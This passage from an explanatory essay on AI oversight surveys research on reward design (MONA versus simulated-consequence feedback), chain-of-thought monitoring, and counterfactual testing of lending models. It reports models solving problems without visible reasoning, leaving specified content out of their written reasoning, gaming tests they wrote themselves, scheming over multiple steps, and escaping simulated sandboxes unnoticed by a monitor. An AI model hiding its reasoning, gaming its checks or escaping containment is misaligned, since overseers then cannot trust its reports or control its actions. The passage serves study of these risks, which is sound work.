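Farquhar and colleagues accept that RLHS addresses flattery, which MONA can't fix, but they argue that feedback based on consequences encourages multi-step schemes. Their loan experiment with simulated results supports this argument. The shopping chatbot is open to the same risk in principle, because it can influence what the simulated customer buys and expects, though it can't change a television's resolution. Neither group tested both methods on the same task.

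Simulated consequences are a better basis for reward than approval in advance when the AI can't alter the facts that determine the outcome and knows things the rater doesn't. Approval in advance is safer when the AI can influence the measurement, as it could when it wrote its own tests, and when the overseer understands the work well enough to recognise a good step.

### Reading the reasons instead

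People judging an AI's decision would rely less on its results if they could read why the AI made it. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, in what is called a chain of thought, and developers use other AI systems to check it for signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik et al., 2025) recommends investing in these checks alongside other safety methods, but warns that they miss some misbehaviour and that future changes in how developers build models could make them less useful.

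In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK's AI Security Institute that some of the properties these checks rely on are already weakening, and faster than the institute expected. One of its tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best result from earlier models. A reviewer of such a model's output may find a correct answer with no reasoning.

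The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this consistently over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models leave content out without instructions.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to check by reading their reasoning as they become more capable. Their research at OpenAI found that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning can also make models better at controlling what they write. They call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

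O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems undermine accountability when people can't monitor them. Strict liability could preserve some accountability, since a court wouldn't need to know why the AI acted as it did. The court would still have to decide whether the AI caused the harm, which requires judging what would have happened otherwise.

Judges can't always rely on watching an AI's actions, either. The AI Security Institute asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

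Developers can also change one fact and run the AI again. To find out whether their loan models were using nationality, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality on each application and left everything else alone, including the decision they counted as correct. The score of the model with ordinary training fell sharply, while the score of the model trained with MONA barely changed. They could show whether nationality influenced the decisions without trusting the models' written reasons or waiting to see which borrowers repaid. A bank could test a lending system the same way before using it, although it would detect only the influences it thought to test.
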